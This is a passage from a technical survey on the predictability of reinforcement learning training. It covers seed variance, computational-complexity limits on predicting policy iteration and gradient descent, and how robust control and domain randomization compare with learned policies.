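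*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) offers an explanation for why policy gradient methods work on robots even though landscapes can be this rough. During training, the policy usually adds random noise to its actions, so the algorithm climbs an average over nearby actions, which is smoother than the original landscape. This smoothing follows the same mathematics as heat spreading through a material, with the variance of the noise in place of time, so narrow ripples disappear first. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces the height of a ripple 0.1 wide by more than 99%, but that of a ripple 1 wide by only about 5%.

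The smoothing can also remove the best policy. A simulated drone with two propellers stays level only if both push equally hard, so its best policy is a narrow spike in the landscape. When the researchers started training at that policy, the return fell after one round of updates and never recovered. They also trained the hopper to stand, using four levels of noise and five seeds for each. Training succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5. It was unstable at 0.005, which left the landscape too rough, and at 5, which blurred it too much.

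Engineers usually want a robot's final policy to have no random noise, so the noise must eventually shrink. As it shrinks, the roughness returns, and a tiny disturbance can change where training ends. A continuous curve with no defined slope at any point has a local maximum in every interval, so training might stop at any of infinitely many places.

After successful training, though, the landscape around the hopper's policy was smooth. The policy kept the hopper upright, and this stable motion did not amplify small differences. Chaos may therefore matter most early in training, while the agent is still falling over. These experiments measured landscapes and returns, so although they make it plausible that chaos leads different seeds to different policies, they don't show how often this happens.

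### How much scores vary between seeds

In the best-known demonstration, Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. The runs differed only in their seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. Someone who saw only the two average curves would probably have thought they came from different algorithms. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 that chance alone would produce such a difference.

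This probability should not be taken too literally. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will look much more lopsided than others. The points on a learning curve are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements. Still, the experiment shows that an average of five runs can be misleading. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives another example from HalfCheetah, in which two algorithms with the same true performance were compared using five seeds each, and the difference between them passed a standard test of significance ($p = 0.031$).

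Other results are much more stable. Henderson and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on several simulated robots and estimated the average return of each combination. The table shows some of these estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. ACKTR is another policy gradient algorithm, and Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
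|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1,254.5 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235) |
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) |

On the hopper, TRPO's interval extends less than 4% on either side of its average, while the top of DDPG's interval is almost four times the bottom. So how much scores vary on the same task can depend on the algorithm. The hopper has a rough landscape, yet TRPO and PPO scored more consistently on it than on HalfCheetah, which Henderson and colleagues describe as having more stable dynamics. A rough landscape around an untrained policy is therefore a poor predictor of how much the final scores will vary.

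The choice of software implementation can matter more than the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. Someone who knows only the reward and the name of the algorithm therefore lacks much of the information needed to predict the result.

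Results in video games are also mixed. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game. Each agent then played 100 games. In some combinations, all ten agents had a similar spread of scores, but in Space Invaders the ten agents' combined scores formed two separate clusters.

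Clary and colleagues also found that a single trained agent's scores could vary widely from one play of a game to the next. In Breakout, the scores of agents trained with PPO covered almost the whole range possible on the first level. If each agent plays only a few times, this variation can look like a difference between seeds. An average can also be a score that agents rarely get. In Q\*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two common ranges of scores, and their average of about 2,425 was among the rarest results.

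### The same score does not mean the same behaviour

Different policies can earn the same return, as on the 4 by 4 grid, so stable scores across seeds do not show that an algorithm learns the same policy each time.

Differences between training runs can affect whether a policy works outside simulation. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on several tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole. Their system, OmniReset, starts training episodes from many different positions of the arm and the object. The reward includes terms for success, distance to the goal and smooth movement, but does not depend on how the robot reorients the peg. With some seeds, the robot learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but was prone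 to failure on a real robot, where it requires precise timing and an accurate gripper.

The researchers' solution was to train several policies with different seeds, then add random noise to each policy's actions in simulation and keep the policy that still succeeded most often. They say that this test agreed well with performance on the real robot, but they don't give the number of seeds or the strength of the agreement. The method uses the differences between runs to find a better policy, but it does not make the outcome of a run more predictable.

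Mendi and Bent found large differences between runs in how their language model used the reasoning it writes before deciding whether to speak. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they changed it in two ways and counted how often the decision changed. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning, 27.7% of the original model's decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, 40.3% changed. The difference, 0.126, is the "dependence gap". A positive gap suggests that the first half of the reasoning makes the model more likely to reach its original decision.

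They then trained the model with two different rewards. One rewarded only correct decisions. The other added a bonus of 30% if the decision was correct and cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. For each reward, they did three runs with different seeds and measured the dependence gap:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
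| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With the simpler reward, the gap was negative for one seed and positive for the other two. Those three results span 0.180, while the averages for the two rewards differ by only 0.056. The bonus greatly increased the gap with seed 2 but reduced it with seed 3, so testing only one of those seeds would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the other. All six runs started from the same language model, so different starting weights don't explain the different results.

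Tests within a single run would not have revealed the problem. The gaps of −0.070 ($p = 0.0015$) and +0.110 were both statistically significant. But each test treats the conversations as the sample, so its result applies only to one trained model. Estimating the effect of a reward requires treating each training run as a single observation, and there are only three runs per reward here. That is too few to tell whether the bonus has any effect, or how often the gap would be negative in more runs.

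The share of runs that end badly can be calculated for the two arms, but for a robot or a language model, researchers usually estimate it from many runs. A few successes are weak evidence that failures are rare. The two-arm learner ends on the worse arm 45% of the time, yet there is still a probability of $0.55^5$, or about 5%, that five runs all end on the better arm. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% at the same 5% level would take 29 runs without a failure. Training a peg insertion policy from scratch took Yin and colleagues about 8 hours on four graphics processors, so 29 such runs would take more than 900 processor-hours.

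## Can the learned policy be computed without running the training?

Because repeated runs are expensive, it would help to calculate where a run will end without carrying it out. For a very simple learner this is possible. Take the one-weight network from the last section, with an agent that keeps choosing action $a$. Each update moves $w$ part of the way towards $1 + 0.9w$. If it moves a tenth of the way, every update replaces $w$ with $0.99w + 0.1$. Starting from just above 0, the weight after $k$ updates is almost exactly

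$$w_k = 10\,(1 - 0.99^k).$$

This gives 6.34 after 100 updates, and the answer for a million updates takes no longer to work out.

*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) describes a similar shortcut for models with many weights. It works when the error is a quadratic function of the weights, as it is when fitting a line by least squares. Each training example then changes the weights by a fixed linear rule, which a matrix can represent. Multiplying the matrices for 100 examples gives one matrix for a whole pass through the data. Squaring that matrix gives two passes, squaring again gives four, and so on. A million passes take fewer than 140 matrix multiplications instead of 100 million updates, although rounding limits the precision.

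The shortcut fails when an update depends on a comparison, such as which of two actions currently looks better, and reinforcement learning algorithms make such comparisons constantly. The best-studied case is policy iteration, an older algorithm with no neural network, exploration or random seed.

### Policy iteration, step by step

Policy iteration computes an optimal policy for someone who already knows the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. It starts from any policy $\pi$ and repeats three steps:

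1. Evaluate the policy by solving a set of linear equations for the value $V_\pi(s)$ of every state.
2. Compute the appeal of every action, which is how much the agent would gain by taking that action once and then following $\pi$. Without discounting, the appeal of action $a$ in state $s$ is
$$R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s') - V_\pi(s).$$
3. Change the policy in one state, so that it takes the action with the highest appeal.

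The algorithm stops when no action has a positive appeal. Choosing the action with the highest appeal in step 3 is called Dantzig's rule, after the mathematician who introduced it for linear programming. The appeal is the exact version of the advantage that PPO estimates from experience.

Suppose an agent in a hall can leave with nothing, enter room A or enter room B. In each room it can take a prize of 10 or a prize of 4, and then the episode ends. The starting policy leaves the hall with nothing, takes the 10 in room A and takes the 4 in room B, so the values are 0 for the hall, 10 for room A and 4 for room B. The appeal is 10 for entering room A, 6 for taking the larger prize in room B and 4 for entering room B. Dantzig's rule switches the hall to "enter A", and in the next round it switches room B to the larger prize. Entering room B would now also earn 10, but the hall is already worth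 10, so the appeal is 0 and the algorithm stops.

The environment has two optimal policies, one for each room, and the algorithm returned the one that enters A. If the starting policy had taken the 4 in room A and the 10 in room B, the algorithm would have returned the one that enters B.

Every switch makes the policy strictly better, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy. There are finitely many policies, so it must stop, and a policy with no appealing switches is optimal. But it may visit a great many policies first.

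### Predicting the outcome is PSPACE-complete

How hard is it to predict what this algorithm will do? Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, studied two questions about a given environment, starting policy and action:

- Does the optimal policy that Dantzig's rule finds use the action?
- Does Dantzig's rule ever switch to the action, even if it later abandons it?

They proved that both questions are PSPACE-complete, no matter how the algorithm breaks ties.

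PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Both questions belong to this class because a computer can run policy iteration and keep only the current policy in memory. "Complete" means that they are also as hard as any problem in the class, since a fast method for either would give a fast method for every PSPACE problem. One example is deciding which player can force a win in chess, generalised to boards of any size.

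A method is "fast" here if it takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that some PSPACE problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method can predict the result of policy iteration in every environment. The theorem does not rule out a method that takes more than polynomial time but is still faster than running the algorithm.

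### How an environment can contain a computer

The proof starts from a problem about a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates that turns one string of $n$ bits into another. The circuit runs $2^n$ times (about $10^{15}$ for 50 bits), and each output becomes the next input. The problem is to decide whether a certain bit of the final string is 0. In general this is PSPACE-complete, because a circuit can carry out one step of any computation with limited memory. For some circuits the answer is easy. For example, a circuit that adds 1 to a binary number, and goes back to zero after the largest number, returns to its starting string after $2^n$ rounds.

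Fearnley and Savani showed how to turn any such circuit into an environment of moderate size in which policy iteration carries out all the rounds. The values of certain states represent bits, with high for true and lower for false. An OR gate contains a state from which the agent can move to either of the gate's two inputs. Policy iteration changes the policy at that state to choose the input with the higher value, so the state gets a high value if at least one input is true.

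The switches also have to happen in the right order. Fearnley and Savani control the order with an action that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the destination is worth 100 more than the present state, and $p$ is 0.05. The action's appeal is only 5, because appeal counts a single attempt. But an agent that adopts the action keeps trying until it succeeds, so the state's value rises by the full 100. A designer can therefore delay a switch without changing how much value it eventually adds. NOT gates depend on this. Switching a NOT gate's output to true has an appeal of 4 if the input is false, but only 1 if the input is true. In the second case, Dantzig's rule always chooses another switch with a higher appeal while the circuit is computing.

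Another part of the environment acts as a clock. It has two states that alternate as the more valuable one over $2^n$ phases. The environment also contains two copies of the circuit. In each phase, one computes while the other loads the result into its own inputs, and then they swap roles. When the clock stops, the circuit has run $2^n$ times. Another component makes the final policy depend on the chosen bit.

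### Finding an optimal policy is easier than finding this one

Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can find an optimal policy for Fearnley and Savani's environment reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The hard part is predicting which of the environment's optimal policies the algorithm they study will return, as with the 512 optimal policies on the 4 by 4 grid.

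This difficulty disappears if an environment has only one optimal policy, because one can compute that policy and check whether it uses the action. Fearnley and Savani acknowledge this as a possible criticism of their result about the final policy. They add that slightly changing the numbers might leave only one optimal policy, as the small penalty on upward moves did for the grid.

The result about switches also holds when there is only one optimal policy. Even when the final policy is easy to compute, it can be hard to tell whether the algorithm will pass through a policy that uses a particular action. This matters because people usually stop reinforcement learning algorithms early, so they get an intermediate policy.

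The same problem remains when the algorithm changes many states at once. Friedmann (2011), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms*, showed that this variant can take exponentially many steps in two-player games. Fearnley and Savani (2015), in *The Complexity of All-Switches Strategy Improvement*, proved that predicting its switches and its final strategy in such games is also PSPACE-complete.

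### When the hardness disappears

If an algorithm always finishes in polynomial time, predicting its outcome can't be PSPACE-complete unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time, because running the algorithm reveals the outcome. The theorems therefore apply only where policy iteration can take more than polynomial time.

With a fixed discount factor, such as 0.9, Dantzig's rule always finishes in polynomial time. Post and Ye (2012) proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* that this also holds for any discount factor if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. Neither result applies to Fearnley and Savani's environment, which has random transitions and no discounting.

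The number of steps also depends on the exact update rule. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs environments without randomness in which Howard's rule, which updates every state at once, takes exponentially many steps, while Dantzig's rule takes only polynomially many. These environments are very artificial. By the paper's formulas, the smallest has 363 states, makes the policy count from 0 to 7 in binary, and has a discount factor within $10^{-218}$ of 1.

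An opponent can make Dantzig's rule slow again. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) describes a game with 126 states in which the rule makes 2,097,130 switches. Without the opponent's option of sending play back to the start, the rule makes 20. Yet a direct method solves the original game in time proportional to its size, so a very long run does not always mean that the solution is hard to find.

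Experience with linear programming is another reason not to expect the worst case. In Fearnley and Savani's environment, policy iteration with Dantzig's rule takes the same steps as the simplex method. Engineers have long used that method to solve linear programs, and it usually works well in practice even though it is very slow in the worst case. Spielman and Teng showed that a version of it takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the numbers in a problem.

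None of these theorems shows that an ordinary training run is unpredictable, since anyone who can finish the run can compute its outcome that way. They also don't settle the practical question of whether someone could predict the outcome of an eight-hour run in eight minutes.

### Gradient descent

Chatziafratis and colleagues found a similar result for gradient descent, which is closer to how neural networks are trained than policy iteration is. They considered a learner that starts with all its weights at 0 and repeatedly cycles through a list of training examples in a fixed order. For support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, they proved that deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. They extended the construction to neural networks with one hidden layer.

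The proof again builds a circuit. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit not yet computed, and chosen examples carry out the logic. Two examples, both labelled +1, are enough to erase a bit. On an example with this label and input $x$, the classifier adds $x$ to the weight $w$ if $wx$ is less than 1, and otherwise leaves $w$ unchanged. The first example has $x = -2$. If $w$ is −1, the product is 2 and nothing changes. If $w$ is +1, the product is −2 and $w$ becomes −1. Either way $w$ is now −1, and the second example, with $x = 1$, brings it to 0.

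In the version with a small penalty on large weights, the classifier still ends up close to the best possible weights. Someone could therefore predict its approximate weights and its error quite well, even though computing the exact sequence of weights would remain intractable. The Breakout experiment showed the same gap between an agent's average score and its score from one starting position.

The result closest to ordinary training concerns a single pass through the data with a learning rate that shrinks over time. Chatziafratis and colleagues say their method shows that predicting the exact weights in this setting is P-complete, which means the problem can be solved in polynomial time but probably can't be sped up much by dividing the work among many processors. If so, there is no general way to skip ahead by calculating different parts of the run at once. This result also applies to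 the worst case, where someone has chosen the examples to make prediction hard. In reinforcement learning, the environment and the agent's own actions would have to produce such examples.

Other work on gradient descent addresses different questions. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) studies how hard it is to find any point where gradient descent could stop, rather than the one it reaches from a given start. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, in a polynomial number of steps, gradient descent can't learn every function that a modest neural network can represent. The proof relies on functions such as parity, which is 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. According to the paper, most functions may still be easy to learn.

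### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's best action depends on what the others are doing. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied a standard model of this called replicator dynamics. If $x_i$ is the share of the time that players use action $i$, and $A$ is the table of payoffs, the share changes at the rate

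$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big((Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T}Ax\big).$$

The bracket is the action's payoff minus the average payoff, so players use an action increasingly often while it does better than average. Andrade and colleagues constructed a game in which these dynamics can simulate any computer program. As a result, whether the players' behaviour will ever enter a given region is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

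This result is stronger than PSPACE-hardness, but it depends on shares that change continuously and have unlimited precision. For the version that proceeds in steps, the researchers could prove only that it can imitate programs for a limited time, and they left open whether it can do so indefinitely. Their game may also need up to about $10^{17}$ actions, although they expect that a smaller game would be enough. They also stress that particular games may be perfectly predictable.

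Here too, averages can be easier to predict than details. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) shows that learning in games can imitate essentially any pattern of behaviour. In the paper's example, the players' average regret against the best single strategy in hindsight still falls quickly to zero, as theory predicts.

### What the halting problem does not show

People sometimes cite the halting problem or Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can know what an AI system will do. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop, and no program can answer it correctly for all programs. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do (*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024).

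Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program. They do not rule out proving a property of one particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also notes, and they do not apply to a restricted class of programs that always stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that questions about such networks are decidable, though intractable.

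For example, suppose a policy reads 20 on-off sensors and someone wants to know whether it ever moves forward when the obstacle sensor is on. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. If the policy instead reads an image of 84 by 84 pixels, each with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has about 17,000 digits. The question is still decidable, but checking every image is infeasible, so verifiers need methods that don't test each one individually.

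A training run with a fixed number of steps always ends, so which policy it will produce is a decidable question that can be answered by running it. A simulated run with no set end still uses limited memory, so if it is deterministic, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself.

Undecidability can return if an agent has unlimited memory and time. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to set the weights of a recurrent network, which feeds its state back in at each step, so that it runs any chosen program. It also cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can imitate any program if they can write and reread enough text. Whether such a system will ever produce a certain word can then be undecidable. In practice, a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With 100,000 possible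 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ full-length texts, a finite number but far too many to check one by one.

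## How does a designed robust controller differ, and when is a learned policy just as predictable?

Control engineers often avoid having to check a finished policy by first deciding which property they need, then calculating a controller that has it. In robust control, a field that took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s, they calculate one controller that has the property across a range of possible environments, because they rarely know the real one exactly.

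### Designing a controller around a property

A robust design has four steps:

1. Write down a model of how each action changes the state.
2. State the uncertainty set, the range of systems to which the real one might belong.
3. State the property that the closed loop must have. The closed loop is the controller and the system taken together, with each action changing the next situation.
4. Solve for a controller that has the property for every system in the set.

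Suppose a trolley should stand at a mark on the floor. Its distance from the mark is $x$, and at each step the controller commands a movement $u$. The trolley's next position is

$$x' = x + b\,u,$$

where $b$ is how far it really moves for each unit commanded. Slipping wheels make $b$ smaller than 1, and oversized wheels make it larger. Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, so the controller should approach the mark without making large movements.

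The engineer's best guess, called the nominal value, is $b = 1$. For this value, suppose the lowest possible total cost from $x$ is $px^2$ for some number $p$. Then

$$p x^2 = \min_u \big[x^2 + u^2 + p\,(x+u)^2\big].$$

The best action is $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}x$. Substituting it gives $p = 1 + \frac{p}{1+p}$, or $p^2 = p + 1$. This is the problem's Riccati equation, and its positive solution is $p = 1.618$. The optimal controller is therefore $u = -0.618x$. If the trolley starts 10 units from the mark, it is 3.8 units away after one step and 1.5 after two, and the total cost is 161.8.

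The engineer can also calculate what happens if the guess is wrong. With this controller, $x' = (1 - 0.618b)\,x$. The distance shrinks at every step if $1 - 0.618b$ is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for every $b$ between 0 and 3.24. The engineer knows the action in every state, the total cost and this stable range before switching the controller on.

So far, the engineer has optimised for one value of $b$ and then checked the others. A robust design starts with the full range of values $b$ might take, say 0.5 to 4. At $b = 4$ the controller above overshoots, and each error is 1.47 times as large as the last. But any controller $u = -kx$ with $k$ between 0 and 0.5 is stable for every $b$ in the range. Of these, $k = 0.444$ has the lowest worst-case cost, $3.03x^2$. If $b$ turns out to be 1, its cost is about 7% higher than that of the optimal controller.

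The designer of a robust controller makes stability a requirement from the start. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and a training environment, and finds out afterwards whether the policy is stable and for which values of $b$. A reward that penalises large distances makes stable policies score better in training, but it doesn't make the algorithm check values of $b$ that never came up.

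### Small gain and H-infinity design

With many states and actions, there is usually no simple formula for the stable range. Engineers can use the small-gain condition instead. Write $b = 1 + \delta$, so that

$$x' = x + u + \delta u.$$

The trolley now behaves like the nominal model with an extra push $\delta u$. The push moves the trolley, the movement changes the next command, and the command changes the next push. If a signal always shrinks as it goes around this loop, it dies out.

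In the nominal loop with $k = 0.618$, a steady extra push of 1 leads to a steady command of −1. No other pattern of pushes produces commands that are larger overall, so the gain from push to command is 1. The error multiplies the command by $\delta$, so the product of the two gains is below 1 if $|\delta| < 1$. Every $b$ between 0 and 2 is therefore safe.

The condition is cautious, since the true range extends to 3.24. However, besides a wrong constant, it also covers an error $\delta$ that changes from step to step or depends on earlier commands, provided the gain of $\delta$ stays below 1.

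H-infinity design chooses the controller with the smallest worst-case gain. Suppose an outside force $w$ also pushes the trolley, so that $x' = x + u + w$, and the engineer wants $x$ and $u$ together to stay small compared with $w$. For $u = -0.618x$, the worst case is a steady push of 1. The trolley settles at 1.618 with a command of −1, so the gain is $\sqrt{1.618^2 + 1} = 1.90$. For $u = -x$, it settles at 1 with a command of −1, so the gain is $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$. No controller that works from the trolley's positions has a lower worst-case gain.

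But $u = -x$ is stable only for $b$ between 0 and 2, a narrower range than before. In this case, the design guarantees the resistance to outside pushes that the engineer asked for, but reduces how much $b$ can vary before the system becomes unstable.

### Optimal controllers can be fragile

The controller $u = -0.618x$ is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost when the controller sees the whole state. In continuous time, every LQR loop stays stable if an action has at least half its expected effect, with no upper limit (the gain margin), or if its timing is off by up to a sixth of a cycle (the phase margin). The trolley's gain margin has a finite upper limit because its controller acts only once per step.

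*Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) applies this result to an aircraft. It compares an LQR design with a backstepping design and finds margins of similar size for the case it analyses, but only the LQR margins are guaranteed for every flight condition that a production design has to cover. The LQR design also includes a component that estimates disturbances from the sensor readings. This component doesn't affect the guarantee for the actions, but it makes the loop unstable if the yaw-rate signal becomes about 40 times too strong.

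The guarantee no longer holds when the controller has only noisy measurements of part of the state. The standard solution, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, combines the LQR controller with a Kalman filter, which calculates the best estimate of the state. This combination minimizes the average cost, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no stability margin is guaranteed for all such controllers.

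Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. Let $m$ be the real effect of an action divided by the effect the model predicts, so that $m = 1$ if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

$$1 + (1 - m)\,d f > 0.$$

Here $f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}$ measures how strongly the controller reacts to the estimated state, and $q$ is the weight of state errors in the cost. The term $d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$ measures how strongly the filter reacts to the measurements, and $\sigma$ is the intensity of the random disturbances. If $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1,000, then $d$ and $f$ are both about 33.7 and their product is about 1,135. The condition then fails when $m$ exceeds 1.0009. Increasing $q$ and $\sigma$ further can make the tolerance arbitrarily small.

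Learning does not remove this fragility. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted the example to discrete time steps. The optimal controller became unstable if its actions were 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than expected. They then searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the reward, from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy cost only 8.3% more than the optimum, but actions 1.1% too strong still made it unstable. Nothing in the reward had measured robustness. (To save time they calculated the gradients exactly, where a real learner would estimate them from simulations.)

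Their remedy is to disturb the actions at random during training. Larger disturbances make the policy more robust but raise the value of the cost function. The method improved the margins in Doyle's example and in a simple model of a flexible structure. As in robust design, the designer must think about robustness beforehand, but the method doesn't prove that the resulting policy is robust.

Engineers still run into Doyle's result. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) calculates controllers for an alignment system at the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem improved the margins.

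An LQG controller can still tolerate some model error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives how much a given controller can tolerate, and shows that for smaller errors the extra cost grows only with the square of the error. But this amount depends on the system, and Doyle showed that no single amount works for all systems, so an engineer has to calculate the margins of each design.

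### Where the guarantee ends

A guarantee covers only the systems in the uncertainty set. The trolley's model assumes that each command takes effect immediately. If commands arrive one step late, $u = -0.618x$ is stable only for $b$ below 1.62, so a trolley with $b = 2$, well inside the original range, overshoots by more each time. If commands arrive two steps late, even a trolley with $b = 1$ swings back and forth forever. The small-gain calculation does not cover the delay either, because a late command can be the opposite of the intended one, which makes the error twice as large as the command.

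An engineer can make the set wider, but the controller then performs worse. If $b$ may be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the best worst-case choice is $k = 0.198$, with a worst-case cost of $26.5x^2$. With this $k$, the cost is 80% above the optimum even if $b$ is actually 1. If $b$ may be negative as well as positive, no fixed $k$ works, because the required sign of $k$ depends on the sign of $b$.

Limits on the actions can also invalidate a guarantee that assumes a linear system. Suppose $x' = 1.1x + u$ and the motor can't move the trolley more than 1 unit per step. Once the trolley is more than 10 units away, no controller can bring it back, although many controllers would stabilize the system if the motor had no limit.

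The largest obstacle is often getting a model of the system. A trolley's model fits on one line, but nobody has equations that describe how a reader will judge a language model's answer. Reinforcement learning can work without equations, provided the agent can try actions and receive rewards. This is a large part of its appeal, and also a reason designers who use it often have no uncertainty set to design for.

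### Training on randomized dynamics

Domain randomization, like robust control, accounts for variation in the system being controlled, but it doesn't prove that the policy will work across that variation. The designer varies the simulator's properties, such as masses and friction, between training episodes, and the algorithm looks for a single policy with a good average return. This often produces policies that work on real robots.

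*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller from limited data: designing for the best estimate of the system, minimising the worst case over a range of plausible systems (robust design), and minimising the average over that range. In one example, the true system is $x' = 1.05x + u$, the coefficient 1.05 is estimated as 1.01, and large actions are heavily penalised. Designing for the estimate gives $u = -0.0424x$, which leaves the loop unstable, with the real state growing by about 0.8% per step. A robust design over any range that lies between 0.3 and 1.8 and includes the true value gives a stable loop.

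In experiments on a linear system with three state variables, repeated with 500 seeds, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with less data than a design that treated the estimate as exact. With more data, domain randomization caught up with that design faster than robust control did. Fujinami and colleagues also note that robust control requires demanding computations even for linear systems whose state is fully visible, while domain randomization can use ordinary gradient methods.

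They proved that, with enough data, the performance shortfall of domain randomization shrinks at the best possible rate. They could not prove its advantage when data are scarce. In particular, they could not rule out that a controller that performs well on average does very badly on systems close to the true one.

In the trolley example, a controller can have the best average cost and still fail on some trolleys. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 simulated trolleys have $b = 1$, one has $b = 4$, and each episode lasts five steps. The controller with the lowest average cost has a $k$ of about 0.56. It makes the rare trolley's distance from the mark grow by about a quarter at every step, but the other 999 trolleys outweigh this in the average. This can happen because training episodes end. If they never ended, the rare trolley's cost would be infinite, and no controller that failed on it could have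 the best average.

*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) provides a partial guarantee. The method draws linear systems at random and uses policy iteration to improve one controller for all of them. Each update takes a step small enough to keep every sampled system stable, and the paper proves that such a step always exists. The method has to start from a controller that already stabilises all the samples.

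This guarantee covers the sampled systems, but not necessarily the systems between them. Suppose that under some policy, one system moves the state $(x, y)$ to $(4y, 0)$ and another moves it to $(0, 4x)$. Both reach $(0, 0)$ within two steps. The system halfway between them moves $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 2x)$, so its state doubles in size at every step.

### When policy gradient must find the designed controller

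Now suppose a learner has to find $k$ for the trolley by trial and error. With $b = 1$, the total cost of $u = -kx$ from a distance of 1 is

$$C(k) = \frac{1 + k^2}{2k - k^2}, \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad C'(k) = \frac{2\,(k^2 + k - 1)}{(2k - k^2)^2}.$$

The cost is finite only for $k$ between 0 and 2. In that range its slope is zero only at $k = 0.618$, where $k^2 + k = 1$. A learner that moves downhill in small enough steps therefore ends at the controller from the Riccati equation, wherever in the range it starts.

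The steps do have to be small. At $k = 0.1$ the slope is −49.3. A step of 0.01 times the slope takes the learner to 0.593, but a step of 0.1 times the slope takes it to 5.03, where the loop is unstable and the cost is infinite. Policy iteration needs no step size here. From 0.1 it goes to 0.842, 0.637 and then 0.618. From 1.9 it goes to 0.960, 0.658 and then 0.619.

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that this works with any number of states and actions. Their theorem has the following conditions:

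- The system is linear, the cost is quadratic with positive weights on all states and actions, and the agent sees the whole state.
- The policy is linear, $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is a matrix.
- The starting policy already has a finite cost, so it keeps the system under control.
- The random starting states vary in every direction. A trolley that always started at the mark would have a cost of 0 for every $k$, so the learner would have nothing to learn from.
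- The step size is small enough.

The result is not obvious, because with three or more state variables the average of two good policies can be unstable. The proof relies on an inequality called gradient domination, $C(K) - C(K^*) \le \lambda\,\|\nabla C(K)\|^2$, where $K^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ is a constant for the problem. If the gradient is zero, the excess cost is too, so a learner can't get stuck at a worse policy.

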